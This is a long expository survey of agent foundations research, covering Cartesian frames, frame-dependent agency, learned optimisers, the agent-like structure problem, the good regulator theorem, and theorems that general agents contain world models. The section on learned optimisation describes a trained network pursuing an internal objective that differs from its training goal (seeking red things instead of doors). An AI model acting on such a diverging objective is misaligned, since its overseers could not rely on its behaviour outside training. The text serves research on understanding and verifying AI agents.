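The measure depends on a choice as well. Nothing in the Game of Life is random after the first step, so the probability of a pattern depends entirely on how probable each starting board is. We have to assign those probabilities, and so choose a reference measure, before the method can find the boundary.

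### Many boundaries for one world

Another approach is to accept that the boundary is a choice and study all the possible choices. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a Cartesian frame over a set W of possible worlds as a triple (A, E, ·):

- A is the set of options open to the agent.
- E is the set of states the environment could be in.
- The dot is a function that combines an option a with a state e to give a possible world, a · e.

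We can write a small frame as a table with a row for each option and a column for each state. In an example from a talk by Garrabrant (2020), also called *Cartesian Frames*, a person decides whether to carry an umbrella without knowing the weather.

| | Rain | Sun |
|---|---|---|
| Umbrella | Umbrella in the rain | Umbrella in the sun |
| No umbrella | No umbrella in the rain | No umbrella in the sun |

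A property is a set of worlds, such as the two in which it rains. The agent can ensure a property if some row lies entirely inside the set, and can prevent it if some row lies entirely outside it. The agent controls a property if it can do both. Here, the person controls whether she has an umbrella but not whether it rains.

The agent can observe a property if, for any two of its options, it has an option that matches the first when the property holds and the second when it doesn't. This person can't observe rain, because she has no option like "take an umbrella only if it rains". If we let her see the weather first, she gains that option and its opposite, and the table has four rows.

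*Introduction to Cartesian Frames* describes two further frames over the same four worlds. One belongs to a bystander who has no choices, and the other treats the person and the weather as a single agent. The four worlds have 16 possible properties, including the one that never holds and the one that always does.

| Agent | Size of table | Properties it controls | Properties it can observe |
|---|---|---|---|
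| Person who can't see the weather | 2 × 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Person who can see the weather | 4 × 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Bystander | 1 × 4 | 0 | 16 |
| Person and weather together | 4 × 1 | 14 | 2 |

The powerless bystander can observe everything because "observe" here refers only to what an agent can base its choices on, and someone with a single option trivially follows any rule for choosing. Garrabrant proves that an agent can't both control and observe the same property, as long as its environment has at least one possible state. If a property is observable, each column lies entirely inside or entirely outside it, so the agent's choice of row can't affect whether the property holds.

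Swapping the rows and columns of the first table makes the weather the agent, which chooses between rain and sun, and makes the person, with or without an umbrella, its environment. The framework allows this. It assumes that whatever we call the agent can choose freely, and Garrabrant and colleagues leave probabilities and utilities to later work. Cartesian frames therefore describe the possible boundaries but don't identify which of them enclose an agent, and they don't resolve Emmy's difficulty about choosing.

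### Four conditions, four prior choices

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel and colleagues argue that the boundary is only one of four things somebody has to settle before judging whether a system is an agent. They start from a definition by the philosophers Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde (2009), which they divide into four conditions:

1. Individuality: a boundary separates the system from its surroundings.
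2. Source of action: the system originates its own actions.
3. Normativity: goals or norms regulate how the system interacts with its environment.
4. Adaptivity: the system steers what happens to it in light of those goals.

For the first condition, they borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person who finds their way in the dark by tapping the ground with a stick senses the world through it, so the stick seems to be part of them. If they stop to feel the stick itself, it becomes one of the objects around them. Where we draw the boundary between the person and their environment therefore depends on what the person is doing.

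Abel and colleagues support this with results from reinforcement learning. In *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, Jiang (2019) considers a program that learns to play a video game. Other software first shrinks the game's detailed images. The program behaves the same way whether we count this software as part of the agent or part of the environment, but the best achievable policy can depend on which we choose.

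A simplified version of one of his examples shows why. Suppose a game ends in state A 70% of the time and in state B otherwise. The player presses one of two buttons, also labelled A and B, and gets a reward of 1 if the button matches the state. The software that shrinks the picture removes the only difference between the two states. If this software is part of the agent, the agent receives the full picture, and the optimal policy is to press the matching button, which earns 1 every time. If the software is part of the environment, the two states look identical to the agent, and the optimal policy is to press A every time, which earns 0.7 on average.

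The second condition depends on where an action starts. When a wrecking ball knocks down a wall, the energy comes from the ball and its operator, even though we could describe falling as the wall's action. A bird flapping its wings, by contrast, seems to be the source of its own movement. Abel and colleagues argue that any exact test of where an action starts depends on which causal variables the observer chooses. The third condition needs a rule for which goals count, because every behaviour fits some goal.

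For the fourth, they cite the mathematician Lotfi Zadeh, who argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive with respect to something. A thermostat, for example, is adaptive if any change in its signal counts as adaptation, but not if only a change in its rule counts.

Together, these four choices make up a reference frame. Abel and colleagues admit that they have neither a rigorous mathematical definition of frames nor a formal proof that agency depends on them.

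The argument makes a good case that agency is "frame-dependent" in the sense that we can't say whether a system is an agent without making some choices first. It doesn't show that the answer always changes with those choices. The claim about the source of action, for example, is only that two plausible sets of variables give different answers in some cases. Some systems, such as an adult human, may count as agents under every plausible set of choices.

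### Is agency like velocity?

A quantity can be relative to a frame and still be precise. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, her velocity is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the platform. Both velocities are well defined, and anyone who knows one of them and the train's speed can calculate the other. Some facts, such as whether she bumps into another passenger, are the same in every frame.

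For agency to be relative in this harmless way, we would need rules that convert a verdict in one frame into a verdict in another. Cartesian frames offer something like such rules for the boundary between agent and environment. Garrabrant and colleagues define an operation called externalising, which moves some of an agent's choices into its environment, and an opposite operation called internalising.

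Suppose a thermostat sends "on" or "off", its heater either works or is broken, and a window is either open or closed. That makes eight possible worlds, which we can arrange in a table with a row for each state of the agent and a column for each state of its environment. If the agent is the thermostat alone, the table has two rows and four columns. If the agent is the thermostat and heater together, it has four rows and two columns. Both tables contain the same eight worlds, and we can rebuild either one from the other.

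The agent controls different things in the two frames. The thermostat alone can't ensure that the heater gives out heat, because the heater might be broken. The larger agent can, because "on and working" is one of its rows. The larger agent also always controls whatever the thermostat controls by itself, since a signal that guarantees a result whether or not the heater works still guarantees it when the heater's condition is part of the agent. But if the larger agent controls something, the thermostat may or may not control it. We need the whole table to find out, whereas converting a velocity takes only two numbers.

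Changing the level of description can also be irreversible, unlike converting a velocity from the train's frame of reference to the platform's. In an example from Garrabrant and colleagues, someone either asks for chocolate or doesn't. Chocolate may or may not be available, and the alternative is either an apple or an orange, so the environment has four states. She enjoys either fruit at level 2 and chocolate at level 3. If we record only her enjoyment, the four states reduce to two, and we can't tell which fruit she had.

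Some quantities in reinforcement learning also stay the same wherever we draw the boundary. Jiang points out that the expected reward of a *fixed* policy is one of them. In the game with two buttons, pressing A every time earns 0.7 on average under either boundary. Only the best policy changes, because the boundary determines which policies are available.

Jiang also shows that researchers can sometimes remove the dependence on the boundary from their theories. In one example, two situations are equally common, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 0, and only one action is possible. A learner always predicts a reward of 0.5. If the agent can't tell the situations apart, this prediction is exactly right, and a standard theorem guarantees an average reward of at least 0.5. If the agent can tell them apart, the prediction is wrong in both, and the guarantee falls to −0.5 even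 though the learner behaves the same way. That guarantee is useless because no reward is below zero. Jiang rewrote the theory so that its assumptions don't involve the boundary, and the new version guarantees 0.5 either way.

Similar results are harder to find for the choice of which goals count. A boundary specifies what we are asking about, much as choosing a platform specifies what we are measuring velocity against, but a rule about which goals are meaningful determines much of the answer. If one person prefers simple goals and another prefers those that help most with prediction, no formula converts the first person's verdict on a stone into the second's. The second person has to judge the stone afresh. The two are like Carnap's fishmonger and biologist, who need different concepts of fish for different purposes.

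*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) compares systems only when the choices behind the comparison are the same, so it doesn't need conversion rules. Its definition of an agent requires the observer to specify what counts as outside, which coarse descriptions to treat as objects, two time horizons, and a policy that maintains the object. Something is then an agent if it can keep itself within safe limits, its description as an object is stable, and its actions can affect what is outside. This allows fair comparisons between systems, but researchers who have made different choices can't compare their results.

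Researchers could compare their verdicts if they published the system's full policy and a model of its environment with each one, because others could then repeat the calculation with their own choice of frame. This is easy for a thermostat and feasible for a small program in a simulation. Nobody has such a description of a company or a bacterium, so it is much harder to redo the calculation for them with a different frame.

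## Whether robust optimisation implies an agent's internal structure

Suppose a program controls a heater well in every season, and everyone agrees on its boundary and on which goals count. It might predict the weather and plan ahead, or it might look up each action in a long list. Most of the definitions so far treat these two programs alike, because they depend on what a system does or would do. To distinguish them, we need a definition based on mechanism. Many agent foundations researchers hope to connect the two kinds of definition by proving that anything that performs well enough in enough circumstances must work like an agent inside.

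### Optimisers that search

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its mechanism. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or policies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. A bottle cap isn't an optimiser because it does no searching, but its designer is, because they searched for something that would hold water in a bottle. A look-up table doesn't search either, so it isn't an optimiser, however well it performs.

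The definition mainly concerns trained neural networks, whose own objective may differ from the one that guided their training. Suppose a network learns to reach the doors in a set of mazes where every door is red. It might be searching for ways to reach doors or for ways to reach red things, and its behaviour in those mazes doesn't show which. If someone then paints the doors blue and adds red objects, a network that searches for ways to reach red things could go to those objects as skilfully as it used to go to the doors.

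Hubinger and colleagues distinguish the objective inside the network from the one an observer would infer from its behaviour. A familiar problem with the inferred kind is that an observer can attribute an objective even to a brick. They define the internal kind using the terms "search" and "explicitly represented", but don't define those terms formally. They also assume that a system that searches will have a coherent objective, though they acknowledge in a footnote that search may be neither necessary nor sufficient for having one.

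### Selection and control

Abram Demski wrote *Selection vs Control* partly in response to this definition. He thinks people use "optimiser" for two different things.

*Selection* means trying out candidates, scoring each one and keeping the best. A program that tests thousands of routes and prints the shortest is selecting, and only the route it prints matters. *Control* means steering a single course of events. A heat-seeking missile flies only once, so it can't try a thousand flights and keep the best, and each turn changes which turns it can make next.

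Yudkowsky's measure of optimisation power is fairly objective for selection but much less so for control. The route program's candidates and their scores are explicit, so we can compare the printed route with one chosen at random. For the missile, someone has to decide which other flights were possible and what an unguided one would look like.

Hubinger and colleagues' definition covers only selection, which gives an odd result for some missiles. A missile might keep a simple model of where its target is heading and steer by a fixed formula. It uses a world model to pursue something, yet it has no objective under their definition because it never searches. (Demski isn't sure that real missiles work this way.) Plants don't meet the definition either, but a chess program does because it controls the game by searching through possible moves. Demski suspects that systems become agent-like somewhere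 before they reach this kind of search-based control.

Demski's own distinction between selection and control also has awkward cases. He considers defining selection as a process where only the end result counts, and control as one where every step counts. This works well for slot machines. Suppose one machine pays a coin on 60% of pulls and another on 40%. Someone who only wants to report which is better can pull the worse machine 20 times without making the report less accurate. A gambler who does the same loses 4 coins on average compared with playing the better machine, so the gambler has a control problem. But the definition doesn't fit natural selection, which Demski regards as obviously a selection process. Natural selection acts on living populations throughout and has no final output.

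In "Selection vs Control", Abram Demski suggests that selection and control may be two ways of analysing a system rather than two types of system. We can judge a chess program by how well it does in a real game (control) or by how well it picks high-scoring moves from those it considers (selection). The two terms also mix mechanism with behaviour because, as he notes, selection is a claim about what happens inside a process, while control depends only on how effective the process is.

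A more recent proposal avoids search altogether. Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, argue that behaviour is a poor guide to agency, much as losing one hand of poker is a poor guide to skill. They sort systems into three classes:

- Class I systems respond to their current input and have no memory.
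- Class II systems have a memory but process information by a fixed rule.
- Class III systems change the rule itself as a result of their own activity.

Only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are. This is meant to exclude the thermostat, which Kagan and colleagues put in Class I. But they also say that one can work out a Class I system's input from its output, apart from noise, and one can't tell from a thermostat's "on" signal whether the room is at 15 or 18 degrees. They list another on/off thermostat under Class II. The line between Classes II and III also depends on how one describes the system's rule, as with the controller that tests its connections.

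### Wentworth's version of the question

According to Dovetail, the question of how behaviour relates to structure entered agent foundations with a short 2019 post by Scott Garrabrant. The post asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, but defined neither term. Three years later, Thomas Kwa offered $5,000 for a precise theorem and proof, based on a version of the question by John Wentworth. The theorem would show that if a system steers distant parts of the world into a small part of their state space, it very probably contains a world model and a search process, with the probability approaching 1 for larger or more powerful systems.

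John Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) explains what would count as an answer. Wentworth uses "search process" to mean a part of the system that can take in any of a broad range of goals and return a plan for achieving it, not a procedure that lists every action and checks the results. Apart from random noise, this part must interact with the rest of the system only through the goal it receives and the plan it returns. The world model must also be a separate part, which takes in observations and answers the search process's queries, although Wentworth leaves open what those queries look like.

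Wentworth gives no credit for showing that a system *behaves* as if it had these parts. He also rejects any solution that assumes the environment has no hidden state, since people constantly deal with things they can't see. A proof may use any framework that plausibly applies to the real world, but a disproof has to rule out every such framework. Showing that the claim fails for arbitrary computer programs, for example, isn't enough, because real environments have structure that arbitrary programs lack, such as a limit on how fast information travels.

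Alex Flint tested the claim with some awkward cases. In one, a computer waits 24 hours and then uses a stored security flaw to take over many other computers, affecting distant parts of the world without modelling or planning anything. Another commenter replied that the attack works only until someone fixes the flaw, whereas an agent could look for a new one. A third commenter proposed adding "robustly" to the premise, and Wentworth said he had intended that all along.

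Flint's more serious challenge is a program that plans without ever storing a world model. It starts with some plan, then repeatedly draws several possible world models at random, scores each by how well it fits the data, and adjusts the plan a little to suit each one. It makes larger adjustments for models that score higher.

Suppose the plan is a heater's dial setting, from 0 to 10. The best setting is 10 in winter and 0 in summer, and discomfort grows with the square of the distance from the best setting. The past readings fit winter four times as well as summer. Flint's program draws winter and summer equally often. Each time, it moves the dial in proportion to the distance from that season's best setting, and it gives winter moves four times the weight. The dial settles around 8, where the winter and summer moves balance. An ordinary planner would also choose 8, but it would first calculate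 and store an 80% probability of winter, a figure that Flint's program never stores.

The information still seems to be in the program, because the readings and the scoring rule together determine the 80%. If so, Flint's program is a counterexample only if a world model has to be a separate part, as Wentworth requires. Flint expects his program to generally need more computation than the ordinary planner, and he suggests trying to prove that the most efficient programs keep modelling and planning separate, which his argument does not rule out.

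The converse claim, that agent structure produces agent behaviour, is false. Flint points out that a general-purpose modelling and planning program connected to real sensors and motors would be too slow to do anything interesting.

### Altair's loose formalism

Altair began working on the problem in early 2024 with a team of six, who spent a few hours a week on it. They produced a sketch of a theorem that is missing several definitions.

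Altair does define how a policy and its environment interact. Each has an internal state that changes at every step, and for simplicity every observation and action is 0 or 1. He deliberately keeps the policy and environment separate and leaves embedded agents for later.

He then runs every policy in every environment, discards those that do badly or are too long, and asks what the rest have in common. The hoped-for theorem is that every policy π that remains satisfies

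struct(π) ≥ 1 − ε(t, δ, n)

Here t is how long the policies have run, δ is the largest allowed shortfall from ideal performance, and n is the maximum description length. If ε were 0.3 for some choice of t, δ and n, every remaining policy would have an agent structure of at least 0.7.

| Object | What it is | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Environment class | A set of environments that share the same possible states | Which environments belong to it |
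| Policy class | A set of policies that have a structure as well as a behaviour | Which policies belong to it, and what structure is |
| perf(π, t) | A number for how well π has done by time t across all the environments | A formula |
| Description length | The length of a policy | A way to measure it |
| struct(π) | A number from 0 to 1, where 1 is an ideal agent | A way to calculate it |
| ε(t, δ, n) | The most by which a remaining policy can fall short of full agent structure | A function that is ever below 1 |

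All six have a type, meaning we know their inputs and outputs, but none is fully defined. Altair suggests measuring performance by expected utility, which would need a utility function and weights for the environments. For struct, he has only a working hypothesis about what an agent contains.

The inequality is trivially true if ε is always 1, since struct can't be negative. Altair would like ε to approach 0 for any fixed n as the policies run longer and δ shrinks. His formula has δ going to infinity, but he must mean zero, since δ is a shortfall. He uses a shortfall instead of a minimum score because only finitely many sequences of actions are possible by time t. If the required score kept rising, eventually no policy would reach it, and the theorem would be about an empty set.

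### The table and the wall-follower

Without a limit on length, look-up tables make the theorem useless, because every agent has a table that matches all its actions up to time t. If tables have a struct of 0, as Altair suggests, the inequality can hold only if ε is 1.

The limit works because tables grow exponentially with the number of steps, as in the heater example. Any fixed limit therefore excludes every complete table beyond a certain number of steps, while a program within the limit can run for any number of steps. The limit can't be so strict that it excludes agents too, so Altair makes it at least as long as some policy that is an agent. The limit also has to apply to the policy as built.

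Altair also mentions excluding tables by adding environments that produce observations missing from the table. A policy with agent structure might handle these observations, but a finite table would not.

Under Garrabrant's version of the question, the table can count as evidence for the claim. Nobody would find a table that plays superb chess by writing down moves at random. The practical way to make one is to run a good chess program on every position and record its moves. Garrabrant therefore looks for agent-like architecture both in a program itself and in its causal history, or in whatever process selected it. Look-up tables are then no longer counterexamples, but the claim is less useful for inspecting a particular machine, since the agent might be the machine's designer.

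In Altair's maze example, the rule "stay against the left wall" takes one line to write, so a length limit doesn't exclude it. If the environment class contains only mazes without loops, this wall-follower passes every filter, and ε has to be large. Adding mazes with loops can exclude it, because it may circle an isolated block of wall forever if it starts beside one. But some other short trick might work in the larger class, and Altair doesn't say how diverse the class must be.

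The class of environments can also be too diverse. If it includes every possible environment with equal weight, all policies do equally well on average, as in Hibbard's result for universal intelligence, so we can't infer anything about structure from performance. Any version of the theorem therefore needs a class between these extremes, or a reference measure that weights environments to the same effect.

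Even a complete proof would leave a gap that matters for safety. The inequality gives a minimum amount of agent structure based on performance up to time t, so it can't rule out a planner within the policy that hasn't yet affected its results.

Altair lists other theorems that one might prove. One possible theorem is that only an agent can perform optimally, and another is that no general method can decide whether a policy has agent structure. A third is that policies that do well end up containing a model of their environment, and proofs of this kind exist.

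### The good regulator theorem

The best-known slogan on the subject is the title of a 1970 paper by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby, "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator here is anything that responds to a system's state in order to control the outcome, as a thermostat does with a room, and a good one makes the outcome as predictable as possible.

The good regulator theorem is much weaker than its slogan, "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". As *Robust agents learn causal world models* explains, the theorem shows only that some optimal regulator's response is a deterministic function of the system's state, so a regulator never needs to randomise to be optimal. If "on when cold, off when warm" keeps a room comfortable, that rule counts as a "model" of the room because it is a function of the room's state. But a constant function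 counts too. Where it is always winter, a heater jammed in the "on" position may be an optimal regulator, and it would then also be a model of the room.

The regulator in the theorem also responds directly to the system's state, so it never has to infer or remember anything. In Wentworth's 2021 repair, the regulator instead receives some data about the system and stores a summary of it. It then learns which of many games it has to play, and must choose its action based only on the summary and the game.

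Suppose one weather report implies a 30% chance of rain and another implies 60%. A regulator that stores the same summary for both will act the same way after either. Now suppose the game is whether to pay 45 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if it rains. The best choice is to refuse after the first report and buy after the second, so this regulator gets one of them wrong. With enough different games, any two reports that imply different chances of rain will call for different choices in at least one of them. An optimal regulator's summary must therefore preserve the probabilities, which is much closer to what people mean by a model.

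The repaired theorem can reach a conclusion about the regulator's internal memory because it assumes that the memory exists and that all the data must pass through it. The summary stored there could be in any code, and the regulator could use a look-up table to get from the summary and the game to an action. These limits explain why the repair doesn't already solve Wentworth's problem, which one commenter had asked about. The original theorem is one of the results to which Wentworth gives no credit.

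### Finding a causal model from changes of mind

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt describe the main result of *Robust agents learn causal world models* as a more precise, causal version of the good regulator theorem. They show that if an agent does well under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, one can infer from its choices how the environment works.

Levine explains the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments. For a concrete version, suppose a patient's illness is either bacterial or viral, and the agent can't see which. An antibiotic cures only the bacterial illness and an antiviral cures only the viral one. Utility is 1 for a cure and 0 otherwise. We want to know how common the bacterial illness is, but we can't ask the agent.

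In a simulation, we make the illness bacterial in a randomly chosen share α of patients and leave the others alone. We tell the agent what we have done, but not which patients we changed. If p is the natural share of bacterial cases, the new share is α + (1 − α)p. An optimal agent gives the antiviral while this is below one half and the antibiotic when it is above. We raise α slowly and find that the agent switches at 37.5%. At that point

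0.375 + 0.625p = 0.5

so p is 20%. The agent's change of treatment has revealed the natural rate.

If the agent isn't quite optimal, the answer is less exact. Suppose its regret, the utility it loses compared with the best policy, can be as much as 0.1. It may then pick the worse treatment whenever the bacterial share is between 45% and 55%, so it could switch at any α from 31% to 44%. Someone who assumed the agent was optimal would estimate p at between 11% and 27%, depending on where it switched.

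To find causes, we repeat the experiment after changing something else. If vaccinating everyone in the simulation moves the switching point, the vaccine affects which illness people get. Richens and Everitt combine many such experiments to recover the whole causal graph behind the utility, along with its probabilities. The result is exact if the agent is optimal. Otherwise, the method may miss weak causal links, and its errors grow in proportion to the regret when the regret is small. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to find policies with low regret.

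The theorem has several conditions:

- The agent does well under every "local" intervention and every random mixture of them. A local intervention sets a variable to a fixed value, shifts it or otherwise transforms it, without reference to other variables.
- We know the agent's utility function.
- The agent's decision doesn't affect the rest of the environment. The choice of treatment affects whether the patient recovers but not which illness they had. The heater controller is excluded, because its actions change the room. Richens and Everitt expect that one could remove this condition.
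- The best policy depends on how the environment behaves, and the environment isn't one of a few finely balanced exceptions. For example, a variable that affects only how much the utility varies, and not its average, never changes which action is best. Choices can't reveal anything about it.

The first condition is the most demanding. A doctor who moves to a new ward may face many changes at once, but hardly anyone copes well with every possible change to every variable. Richens and Everitt expect an agent that is robust to fewer changes to reveal a less complete model.

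### Finding a world model from either-or goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a similar theorem for agents whose actions do change the world. The theorem assumes that the environment has finitely many states, and that the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. The agent receives a goal, which may be a chain of up to n sub-goals, such as "reach the door, then open it", or a choice between several such chains. The agent's failure rate is at most δ if, for every goal, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest possible.

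The theorem is that the agent's policy determines an estimate of every transition probability, meaning the chance p that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. The error of each estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof uses goals that force the agent to bet. Suppose a robot can push a sticky door, which opens on 20% of pushes and then closes again. We give it this goal: "Either press the green button now and then have the door open on at most k of your next ten pushes, or press the red button now and have it open on more than k." The robot can't affect how often the door opens, so only its choice of button affects its chance of meeting the goal.

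| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better button |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11% | 89% | Red |
| 1 | 38% | 62% | Red |
| 2 | 68% | 32% | Green |
| 3 | 88% | 12% | Green |

We ask about each k in turn, and the robot changes from red to green at k = 2. An optimal robot does this only if the door opens on about 16% to 26% of pushes. If we ask about 100 pushes instead of ten, it changes at k = 20, which narrows the range to 19.6–20.6%.

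The method still works with a much worse robot. If δ is 0.5, the robot can choose the wrong button as long as that option is at least half as likely to succeed as the other. With 100 pushes, it must still press red for every k up to 17 and green from 22 onwards, so our estimate will be between 18% and 22%. Each push takes two sub-goals and pressing the button takes one, so n is 201, and the general formula guarantees an error of at most 5.7 percentage points. With 10,000 pushes, this bound is ten times smaller. For any failure rate below 100%, the error approaches zero as the chains get longer.

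The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If the door opens on only 0.1% of pushes, the same formula with n = 201 allows an error of 0.45 percentage points, more than four times the true probability. Richens and colleagues conclude that an imperfect agent, or one that pursues only short chains, may not need to learn about unlikely transitions at all. This makes the theorem less useful to anyone worried about rare catastrophes.

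Agents that care only about the next state are exempt altogether. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent's policy, even if optimal, implies nothing useful about the transition probabilities. To open a door on the next step, the agent has to know which action is most likely to open it, but not how likely that action is to succeed.

### A result from Dovetail

The earlier result assumes that the agent always acts the same way in the same situation and can see the full state of its world. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result by removing both assumptions. Cifuentes works at Dovetail, Altair's research group, and the paper is the group's clearest step so far from a loose question to a theorem.

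If the robot tosses a coin to choose its button, its choice reveals nothing about the door. Yet if it plays perfectly afterwards, it achieves the goal exactly half the time whatever k is, because exactly one of the two options comes true. That is always at least half of the best possible probability, so the robot's failure rate on these goals is at most 0.5. Cifuentes therefore requires δ to be below 0.5 for agents that act at random. Under that condition, an agent has to favour the better button whenever the two options differ enough, and the error again falls to zero in proportion to one over the square root of the number of trials.

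Cifuentes also shows that the agent only needs to be good at goals that offer a choice between two chains. The number of these goals grows exponentially with n, while the number of all goals of length n grows doubly exponentially.

Partial observability matters for Wentworth's problem because he ruled out solutions that assume there is no hidden state. The theorem still meets only part of his standard, since its conclusion is about the agent's policy, not the agent's parts.

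### What the policy determines and what the agent contains

The word "contain" in the titles of both papers can mislead, because the theorems are about policies, however a system implements them. They apply to a look-up table as much as to any other implementation. If a table listed the right button for every goal and every history, we could consult it for each k, see where the entries change from red to green, and calculate how often the door opens. The table would "contain" a world model in the sense of the theorem, even though nothing in it would represent the door.

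Richens and colleagues make this sense explicit, writing that learning such a policy is "informationally equivalent" to learning a world model. They present the extraction method as evidence that the policy encodes the model. Levine adds that the causal theorem does not indicate how, or whether, the agent represents the model internally. Whether to call it a world model is partly a matter of terminology, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) finds that people use the term for anything from video generators to learned simulators.

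The theorems do have one consequence for an agent's internal structure. The extraction method is the same for every agent, so a short program could apply it to any agent's policy and print the resulting model. The model's shortest description is therefore at most slightly longer than the policy's. If an environment is complicated, no policy that is good at all these goals can be simple. Combined with Altair's length limit, this means that a policy must hold a certain amount of information about its environment. The information need not be in one place, and the policy need not use it to make predictions.

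The robot also has to know about the door in advance, since it presses the button before its first push. Altair's agent, by contrast, starts with an uninformed world model, improves it as observations come in, and has to do well in whichever environment it meets. We could apply the theorem to such an agent once it has learned enough, with its memory included in the policy. Showing that good performance across many environments requires this kind of learning would take a further proof.

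Neither theorem lets us infer a goal. Richens and colleagues compare three kinds of inference. Planning starts from a world model and a goal and produces a policy. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from a policy and a world model and tries to infer the goal. Their own method starts from a policy and a goal and finds the world model. The experimenter either knows the utility function or supplies each goal as an input, so the agent doesn't need a goal of its own. Without that knowledge, many combinations of beliefs and goals fit the same behaviour.

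Neither theorem shows that the agent plans. The agent could choose the right button by planning, but it could also use a table that someone else filled in, or a program like Flint's that never separates planning from modelling.

Researchers have to look inside a system to find out what it represents. *Robust agents learn causal world models* describes a well-known example from 2022, a language model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. Researchers found a representation of the board in the network's internal activity. When they altered it, the network's predictions changed to match the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. This is direct evidence that the network uses an internal representation, which no theorem about policies can provide. But the representation is of the board's current state, which Richens and colleagues distinguish from a model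 of what each action leads to. The network had also learned only which moves are legal, which doesn't require planning or a goal of winning.

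## Whether vague definitions are what holds the field back

Richens and his colleagues proved their world-model theorems without settling what an agent is, which raises the question of how much the missing definitions matter. One argument implies that they leave the field stuck:

1. To prove a theorem about agents, researchers must first define "agent".
2. The definitions on offer disagree. A working thermostat is an optimising system for Flint, a borderline case for Orseau and colleagues, and not an agent by itself for Kenton and colleagues.
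3. The natural way to choose a definition is to see which one leads to good theorems, as Carnap recommended.
4. So researchers need theorems before they can choose a definition, and a definition before they can prove theorems.

The last step goes too far, because people can adopt a definition provisionally, see what they can prove, and revise it. Altair's *My research agenda in agent foundations* describes such a loop. He tries to become less confused about a concept, defines it formally, tests the definition on key examples and looks for theorems. If his generalisations drift away from an example, he analyses that example again.

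The circle is a practical problem, though, because each pass is slow. *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* had neither a theorem nor a conjecture. Much of the work behind it went into preliminary questions, such as what "structure", "modular" and "heuristic" could mean mathematically. In August 2025, more than three years into his research, Altair still had no theory ready to check against reality, and he would not have been surprised to need a few more years.

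### Deriving a definition from axioms

Altair hopes to escape the circle in the way Claude Shannon arrived at his measure of information. In 1948 Shannon wanted a number for how uncertain we are about which of several events will happen, given their probabilities. He required three things of it:

- A small change in the probabilities changes the number only slightly.
- If all the events are equally likely, having more of them means more uncertainty.
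- If we learn the answer in stages, the total is the sum of the uncertainties at each stage, weighted by how often we reach that stage.

Shannon proved that only one formula meets all three requirements, apart from the choice of unit:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

For example, suppose a thermometer reads comfortable half the time, cold a quarter of the time and hot a quarter of the time. Learning whether the room is comfortable settles a question with even odds, which is 1 bit. Half the time we must also learn whether it is cold or hot, which is another bit. The total is 1 + ½ × 1, or 1.5 bits, and the formula gives the same answer. (Altair mentions four axioms, but Shannon's paper has three.)

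People who disagree about formulas may still agree about such requirements, and Altair hopes the same will be true of requirements for robust optimisation.

Shannon wrote in the same paper that his theory didn't need the derivation, and that the real justification for his definitions would lie in their implications. One implication is that no code can record a long series of independent readings from the thermometer in fewer than 1.5 bits each on average. So people had both Carnap's reason and Altair's for adopting the measure.

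Shannon also started from probabilities, which mathematicians had already defined. Altair's measure of performance has no formula yet, but he suggests one axiom for it. If every state that one policy produces is worse than every state that another produces, the first policy should score lower. This axiom leaves most comparisons open. Suppose one heater policy produces comfort levels of 1 and 9 in the two seasons, and another produces 4 and 5. The first is better on average and the second is better in the worst case, and the axiom allows either ranking.

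The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem is already a derivation of the kind Altair wants. It proves that preferences satisfying four axioms can be represented by a utility function. People still disagree about whether an agent must satisfy the axioms and about what the utility function reveals, so an axiomatic derivation can be mathematically correct without settling what an agent is.

### True names

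In *Why Agent Foundations?*, John Wentworth argues that AI safety needs exact definitions because rough ones fail under optimisation. He tells a story about a Soviet nail factory that made huge numbers of tiny, useless nails when planners rewarded it for quantity, and nails like lumps of steel when they rewarded it for weight. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a stand-in for something we value stops being a good stand-in when people start optimising for it.

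Wentworth uses "true name" for a mathematical formulation that keeps working as intended however hard someone optimises against it. His example is a device that leaks radio signals. Its designers want to be sure that an eavesdropper can't learn anything about the signals inside, but making the correlation between the leaked and internal signals zero isn't enough to guarantee this.

For example, suppose the internal signal is −1, 0 or 1, each a third of the time, and the leaked signal is its square. The correlation is zero because a leaked 1 accompanies −1 as often as 1. But an eavesdropper who hears 0 knows the internal signal exactly, and one who hears 1 can rule out 0.

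The right measure here is mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces Shannon's uncertainty about another. Before listening, the eavesdropper's uncertainty is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Afterwards it is 0 bits a third of the time and 1 bit otherwise, which averages 0.67, so the leak reveals about 0.92 bits. If the mutual information were zero, hearing the leak would never change the probabilities of the internal signals, and no eavesdropper could learn anything about them from it.

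A commenter on *Why Agent Foundations?* objected that nobody can confirm that mutual information is exactly zero, and that in practice it never will be. Wentworth replied that Goodhart problems are about generalisation, not approximation. Suppose a measure of comfort is never wrong by more than 1 point. The heater that scores highest on it can be at most 2 points less comfortable than the best heater, since the measure can overrate the first by at most 1 point and underrate the second by at most 1. Trying more heaters doesn't raise this limit. The number of nails, by contrast, tracked usefulness only while the nails were of ordinary sizes, and the reward gave the factory a reason to make other sizes.

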